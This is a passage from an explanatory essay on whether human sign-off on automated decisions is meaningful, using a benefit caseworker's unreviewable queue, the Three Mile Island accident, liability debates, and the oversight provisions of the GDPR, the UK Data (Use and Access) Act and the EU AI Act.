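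One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the plant had sent the command to close it. The operators reasonably assumed the valve was shut, made the accident worse, and received much of the blame. Like Dana's approval log, the panel showed that an action had been requested, and people read it as proof that the action had happened.

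Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents, so it can't show how often signers take blame that belongs elsewhere. But it would apply in the housing-benefit office if managers disciplined Dana for the misread payslip, announced that they had dealt with the problem, and kept both the software and the queue of 90 drafts.

Ben Green makes a related criticism of the law in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the study of 41 policies. He argues that a policy gives false reassurance when people can't do the oversight it assigns them. Such a policy makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge, and it lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. Mitchell and colleagues see the same gap in rules for AI agents, which list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone realistically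 can.

Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case and approve or reject it. This would be slow, and a small housing office might struggle to produce the evidence. But a review budget and the results of a seeded-error test would be a good start. An office that can't produce even those has little basis for telling tenants that a person checks their letters.

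The usual reply is that personal liability is what makes a signature worth having. A doctor who could lose a licence, or an executive who could go to prison under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, has a strong reason to read before signing. If blame always passed to the institution, signers would have less to fear from signing without review, and institutions are good at spreading blame so widely that nobody feels responsible.

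This is right about people who could have done the review and chose not to, but it doesn't help much when they couldn't have done it. At 12 minutes each, 90 drafts take 18 hours, so nobody can review them all in a seven-hour day, whatever the penalty. Liability also deters people only if they expect someone to find out. The US military can court-martial an officer for a false official statement, yet the officers who spoke to Wong and Gerras kept signing false statements.

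Liability would do more good if people and companies were liable for what they control. Dana should be liable for falsely saying that she compared two figures, provided that she had time to compare them and could have chosen "no review" without punishment. Her managers should be liable for the size of the queue, and the vendor for the screen that hid the pay period. The OCC took roughly this approach when it held Citibank itself responsible for its staffing.

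### What the law means by human involvement

European law has two main sets of rules on this, one about decisions and one about the design of AI systems. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The test of "meaningful human involvement" comes from regulators such as the Spanish authority, which doesn't count token gestures, and the phrase doesn't appear in the article itself.

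Having a person at the end may not be enough if an automated step has in effect already settled the outcome. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

Britain has replaced the Article 22 it inherited with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The statute now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel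 provision for law enforcement, uses the same test.

The ICO published its interpretation for consultation on 31 March in the draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that, in practice, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A caseworker who reviews letters after they have gone out would fail that test, however carefully she reads them.

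The new British rules also make it easier to admit that software made a decision. An organisation that used to need a person's signature to stay outside the ban can now often do without one. In return, it has to tell people about the decision, let them make their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. Whoever handles a tenant's challenge will need the time and authority that Dana lacked.

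Many employers seem to have neither the review nor the safeguards. The ICO examined how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it and stay aware of automation bias.

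A warning at the top of Dana's screen might meet the awareness requirement without changing how she works. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places this requirement on the makers of a system and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The maker of Dana's software doesn't set the length of her queue. A separate article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't specify a caseload.

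These duties were due to begin in August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline.

| Rule | Role of the person | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Must have real influence, or the decision counts as solely automated | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Same basic test, but automated decisions are more widely allowed, with safeguards | 5 February 2026 |
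| AI Act Article 14, for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | Must be able to understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Same | 2 August 2028 |

The two AI Act dates are in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified" it. If courts interpret "separately" strictly, a second officer who hears "that's him, can you confirm?" and then signs will not satisfy the rule.
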